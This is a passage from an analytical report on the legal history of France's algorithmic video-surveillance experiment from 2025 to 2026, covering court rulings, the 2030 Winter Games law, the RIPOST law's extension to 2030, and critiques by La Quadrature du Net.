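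Latombe had gone further in the Assembly, arguing that the Council's 2023 approval of the experiment depended partly on Parliament debating the evaluation report before deciding the next step. The 2023 decision stated this for a permanent scheme, and the April 2025 ruling did not say whether it also applied to a temporary extension. Latombe's prediction of a long delay was partly right, as the government took eleven months to get an extension into law, but not the years he had feared.

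### La Quadrature du Net and the precedent

La Quadrature du Net (2026), in its activity report for 2025, accused the government of ignoring the evaluation's rather negative conclusions. The association had published its analysis of the transport bill but had not run a full campaign, because it was already fighting a law on drug trafficking and lacked the staff for both. The ruling struck down the extension, as the association wanted, without accepting its argument that the surveillance was unjustified. The success was temporary. The government returned to the subject in early summer 2025, and a year later the Council upheld nearly all of the RIPOST law, as La Quadrature du Net acknowledges in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

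The association soon used the decision to challenge another law. In a submission of 27 May 2025, Noémie Levain asked the Council to strike down parts of the drug trafficking law. One of them let intelligence services share certain information with each other without the prime minister's authorisation. A senator's amendment had added this provision to an article about the national anti-drugs office.

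Levain cited the video ruling as a recent example of how the Council applies Article 45. The Council had found that the video extension had no link with a transport bill, even though the experiment would have applied in transport, among other places. She argued that the rules on intelligence sharing likewise had no link with the drug trafficking bill as first tabled. The ruling supports this argument because it shows that a shared field of application is not enough to establish a link. It does not support her separate argument that the new rules violated privacy.

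### The gap after 31 March 2025

The transport law took effect without Article 15, and from 1 April 2025 no law allowed public authorities to run this kind of software on live images of public space. Investigators could still use video analysis software on recorded footage in a criminal inquiry, under separate rules that the CNIL oversees, according to a report of the Assemblée nationale.

Nice wanted to use software to monitor the street outside schools during opening hours, detect illegally parked vehicles and alert the municipal police. The CNIL had inspected the city's systems in April 2023 and later ordered the city to submit its plans for review. On 15 May 2025 the CNIL concluded that existing law did not permit the software's use outside schools. Nice asked the Council of State, acting as the highest administrative court, to annul that opinion.

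Nice argued that the general law on surveillance cameras was sufficient. That law lets public authorities film the street for purposes such as protecting public buildings and recording traffic offences, but it does not mention algorithms. *Commune de Nice* (2026), decided by the Conseil d'État on 30 January, held that the law could not therefore be read as permitting systematic, automated analysis of the images, and that no other provision authorised it. Nice also argued that its software was not "high-risk" under the European AI regulation, but the judges found this irrelevant because the software would still need a basis in French law.

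Article 10 would not have helped Nice even while it was in force, because it did not cover events like children arriving at school. The ruling is important because it gave judicial backing to the CNIL's 2022 position. It also applied that position to software that detected badly parked cars, a much less sensitive use than monitoring crowds.

In Toulouse, which had not taken part in the official experiment, the municipal police tested software from the company Orasio over much of the same period. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026), an October 2026 investigation for the news site Mediacités, dates the trial from 22 March to 1 February 2026 without giving the starting year, which must be 2025 or earlier. If it was 2025, the trial began nine days before the national experiment expired and ended two days after the Nice ruling.

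Toulouse has 710 cameras and 43 video operators. According to Jusquiame, the technology detects, classifies and follows people or vehicles. Orasio's co-founder, Florian Fournier, said on television in May 2025 that the company was technically ready to find a person in live street images from a photograph, if the law ever allowed it. His statement does not show that Toulouse used the product this way.

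The Nice ruling left little doubt that live analysis of the street would have been unlawful, although Jusquiame writes of a legal grey area. If officers only searched recordings at the request of investigators, they could have relied on the separate rules for criminal inquiries.

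## The extensions to 2027 and 2030

After the April 2025 ruling, the government could revive the video experiment only through a bill to which it was clearly relevant. It used the bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, and the resulting law of 20 March 2026 revived the experiment until 31 December 2027. Less than ten weeks later, the Senate voted to extend it to the end of 2030 as part of the RIPOST bill, a long public order bill whose name abbreviates "immediate responses to phenomena disturbing public order, security and tranquillity". The bill also allowed the software to be used in places where no event is taking place.

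### The 2030 Games law

The extension was Article 35 of the Games bill. According to a document by the rapporteur for the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, it appeared alongside articles on vetting temporary transport workers and on banning individuals from places that host major events. The experiment was meant to protect public events, so it was linked to the Games bill in a way it had not been to the transport bill.

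The government had tried to add the same end date to the transport bill a year earlier. The rapporteur told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that this date fell about two years before the Games that justified the extension, and argued that the time was needed for preparation. Several people at the hearings had not been worried about the timetable, since Parliament had passed the law for the 2024 Games only in 2023. The rapporteur replied that every review of those Games had found the preparation time too short, especially for the video software, and that the rush had affected both the choice of products and their configuration. The rapporteur expected the same problems again without an earlier start.

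The 2027 date fits this argument, because operators would test the software first and Parliament would then have two years to decide whether to use it at the Games. Green deputies proposed moving the dates to the Games themselves, which would have matched the experiment to its official justification but left operators learning the software at the last minute again. Other left-wing deputies wanted to delete the article. Neither proposal made it into the law.

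### The RIPOST bill: deletion and return

The Senate passed the RIPOST bill on 26 May 2026, according to *RIPOST : comme... une lettre à la poste ?!* (2026), a leaflet by the customs workers' union Solidaires Douanes. Article 19 of the bill extended the experiment to the end of 2030 and opened it to buildings and other places on a list. On 18 June the National Assembly's law committee deleted the article. The reasons given in one amendment to delete it, which the Assembly published, were that the experiment already had until 31 December 2027 to run and that the article widened its scope.

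The government restored the article in the full chamber with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), dated 2 July. It argued that the purposes stayed exactly the same and that the wider scope came from the Senate review by Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie. It also argued that using the software more often and in more varied places would provide more material for the final evaluation.

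The deletion changed how long some authorisations would last. Under the Senate's wording, which the right-wing UDR group tried to restore by amendment in the Assemblée nationale, every authorisation at a listed place would have lasted as long as the authorisation for the cameras. The government's version kept that rule for places at permanent risk but set a renewable three-month limit for places at risk only because of exceptional circumstances.

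*Sous-amendement n°1091* (Vicot, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) would have kept the 2027 end date. The Socialist deputies argued that the experiment's results, notably the false alerts over headlights and homeless people, were known and should lead the government to stop. They also quoted a parliamentary finding that the software is less useful where there are plenty of staff, and suspected that the government meant to put fewer officers on the ground. The finding makes that suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. A majority of deputies rejected the sub-amendment and adopted the government's text.

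The Assembly passed the bill on 15 July. On 20 July, a joint committee of deputies and senators agreed on a final version, which kept the government's wording of Article 19 almost unchanged. Both chambers adopted that version the next day, as the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) and the record of the Assembly's sitting show. Article 19 became Article 50 in the final numbering.

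The last debate, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026), covered dozens of unrelated subjects, from nitrous oxide to illegal raves, and spent a few minutes on the software. Laurent Nuñez, who as prefect of police had favoured renewal before the evaluation was finished, was by then interior minister. He called the software an "indispensable" tool and said Parliament should prolong and widen the experiment. His description fits poorly with the written case for amendment 907, which was that the state still had to find out how useful the software was.

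Pouria Amirshahi, a deputy from the Green group who moved to reject the whole bill, replied that the Council of State had found the software's operational value very uneven, with a risk of discrimination and serious errors. Nuñez cited the same opinion because it found that the bill balanced security and freedoms. The two claims are compatible, since Amirshahi was talking about one article and the minister about the whole bill. Amirshahi also asked who defines what is normal when software looks for "abnormal" behaviour. That objection is too broad for a system limited to eight listed events, although the alerts about homeless people support his point about who bears the errors.

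### The old rules and the new

The table compares the rules before the RIPOST law with those in the joint committee's text, the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l'ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026).

| Rule | Before the RIPOST law | RIPOST law |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025, then 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Purpose | Security of events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people | Prevention of terrorism or serious harm to people |
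| Events covered | Sporting, recreational and cultural | The same, plus any other event particularly exposed to these risks |
| Places covered without an event | None | Buildings and places open to the public on the interior minister's list, and their surroundings |
| Length of authorisation for events | One month at most | One month, renewable |
| Length for listed places | – | Permanent risk: as long as the cameras' own authorisation. Exceptional circumstances: up to three months, renewable |
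| Length for drone images | One month at most | As long as the drone's own authorisation |
| If the conditions lapse | The prefect "may" suspend or end the authorisation | Suspension is compulsory |
| Facial recognition and biometric identification | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Year of the next evaluation | 2027 | 2030 |

The software's purpose has changed, although the government was right that the risks are the same as before. Until 2026, the software was authorised only to protect particular events. It can now run on any day of the year at places on the minister's list.

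The wider definition of events could also cover large political demonstrations, since they draw crowds. The government gave an international summit as its example, but the text is not limited to summits. A prefect who could show a serious risk to people could probably authorise the software at a purely political gathering, which the 2023 wording did not allow. Left-wing deputies raised the right to demonstrate when they challenged the original law, and they would have a stronger case against this version.

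The government's example of a listed place was a tourist site. A major railway station would also seem to qualify, which would give SNCF and RATP the trial on ordinary days that they had asked for. Trains and buses do not seem to be covered on ordinary days, because the article mentions transport vehicles only in connection with events.

La Quadrature du Net warned that prefects could now authorise the software for three months at a time and renew it indefinitely. The three-month limit applies to exceptional circumstances. The rule for places at permanent risk is looser, because camera authorisations normally run for five years and the article sets no shorter limit for the software. A single order signed in late 2026 could therefore cover a site until the experiment ends.

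Parliament tightened one safeguard by requiring the prefect to act when the conditions for an authorisation are no longer met, in line with the Constitutional Council's 2023 reservation. But the new text requires the prefect to *suspend* the authorisation, whereas the Council had required the prefect to *end* it. The article does not specify whether a suspended authorisation can resume without a new order.

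Parliament did not adopt the Defender of Rights' proposal, passed on by the evaluation committee, to publish orders 48 hours in advance. Early publication would arguably matter less for places at permanent risk than for a concert, because people would have years to challenge the order, but it would still matter as much for a summit or a demonstration. Parliament also did not rule out detecting fires and fallen people, the two uses with the worst results, though the government can still remove them by decree.

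### The Constitutional Council's decision

On 14 August 2026, the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law but struck down several provisions (decision 2026-915 DC), according to an AFP report in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). One provision it faulted would have made it easier for police officers and gendarmes to conceal their names in legal proceedings. The Council found the provision's scope too imprecise, as Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) reports, and Nuñez said on 19 August that he had asked for a new draft.

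The Council did not strike down Article 50, but that does not mean it approved the article, because it examines only the provisions that members of Parliament challenge and any others it chooses to raise itself. If it has not expressly upheld an article, a party to a later court case can still ask it to review that article. La Quadrature du Net, which would have had good reason to discuss a ruling on the software, describes Article 50 in detail but reports no reasoning by the Council about it.

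The Council's 2023 decision gives the government limited support for the new version, because it concerned a scheme confined to events, with orders lasting no more than a month. A court could still accept the new version, since its purposes remain serious and the ban on biometrics still applies, but it would have to weigh much longer-lasting surveillance.

### The attempt to add shops

Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, tried to use the RIPOST bill to legalise similar software in shops. His amendment repeated the content of a separate bill of his that was progressing slowly. La Quadrature du Net says the joint committee dropped the amendment. According to the association, many supermarkets already use such software, including products from Veesion, although the Council of State and the CNIL have found it unlawful.

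The rapporteur on the separate bill acknowledged legitimate fears that private users would spread the technology too fast. He responded, in a report of the Assemblée nationale, by rewriting the bill around the safeguards of Article 10. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale also proposed a public evaluation with independent experts, some appointed by the president of the CNIL.

Even with the same safeguards, use in shops would have differed from the experiment, mainly in its purpose. Shops want the software to catch thieves, whereas the Constitutional Council had upheld Article 10 partly because it excluded threats that affected only property. The users would also have been private businesses, which have a commercial interest in the result and no public duty to protect the people they film.

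### Legalisation by small steps

La Quadrature du Net sees the two extensions as part of a "strategy of small steps". It argues that the state introduces the software as an experiment for the Games, renews it with the next Games as a pretext, and then extends it again while still calling it experimental. People get used to the software without any real debate on whether to allow it. The association had already attacked the use of the 2030 Games as a pretext in a post of 28 July 2025. It adds that the authorities interpret "serious risk" so broadly that Taylor Swift concerts and the NRJ Music Awards have qualified.

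In 2023 Parliament authorised the software for less than two years. The experiment is now due to end more than seven and a half years after it began, with a gap of almost a year. The Senate voted for the 2030 date 67 days after the 2027 date became law, so the rapporteur's plan to test first and decide later had no time to produce results. The justification has also changed. The 2030 Games were the reason for the March law, but the government's written case for amendment 907 did not mention them.

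The word "experimental" also has legal consequences. The Constitutional Council demanded that Parliament act on the evaluation if it made the scheme permanent. By setting a new end date with each extension, Parliament can keep the software in use without clearly triggering that condition.

The government's best reply is that the first trial was too narrow because it covered only special events. A trial at a station or a tourist site would show how the software performs on ordinary days. The rapporteurs on the RIPOST bill, Xavier Albertini and Vincent Caure, described the whole text as balanced and proportionate, and Caure said they had worked throughout to keep it constitutional.

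This reply justifies a wider trial, but it does not explain the hurry or the length. Article 50 also does little to make the next trial more informative than the last. It does not require anyone to watch a sample of footage for missed events, and the lack of such a check was the biggest gap in the 2024 figures. Neither the article nor the government's explanation of it specifies a result that would lead to the software's withdrawal. If the only possible outcomes are continued use or wider testing, the experiment is hard to distinguish from a gradual rollout.

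Still, the extensions have met resistance. The Constitutional Council blocked one, a committee of deputies deleted another before the chamber restored it, and the joint committee refused to include shops. The software may still detect only listed events, and both laws kept the ban on facial recognition. La Quadrature du Net's argument is therefore well supported on duration and places. Its older prediction, that accepting this software would open the way to facial and emotion recognition, has not come true in either law.

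The rapporteur on the shops bill, who supported it, presented it to the Assemblée nationale as a continuation of what Parliament had done for the 2024 and 2030 Games. This is the clearest evidence that one authorisation encourages another. The RIPOST law uses a similar model for number plates. Its joint committee text lets intelligence services run a three-year experiment with software that looks for suspicious vehicle movements. As with the cameras, the software may only draw attention to something, and no decision about an individual may rest on its output alone. This experiment is less open than the one with cameras in that the government will not publish the decree that sets the search criteria.

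### The position after August 2026

The interior minister's list of places was still unknown on 9 September 2026, when La Quadrature du Net pointed out that it could affect any town in France. The article sets no maximum number of sites and does not require the minister to consult the CNIL about the list. A prefect must still sign a reasoned order for each place, but the minister's choices will largely determine how far the experiment spreads.

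The suppliers were also unknown. Wintics and Videtics might continue, but if other companies replaced them, the 2024 results would be of little use in judging the new software.

It was also unclear whether the committee that had criticised the software's usefulness would evaluate it again. Prefects can still authorise the software at concerts or matches without a list, because these events do not have to be on one. The government now has until 2030 to deliver the next evaluation, and if it uses most of that time, the Winter Games will be over before Parliament sees the results.
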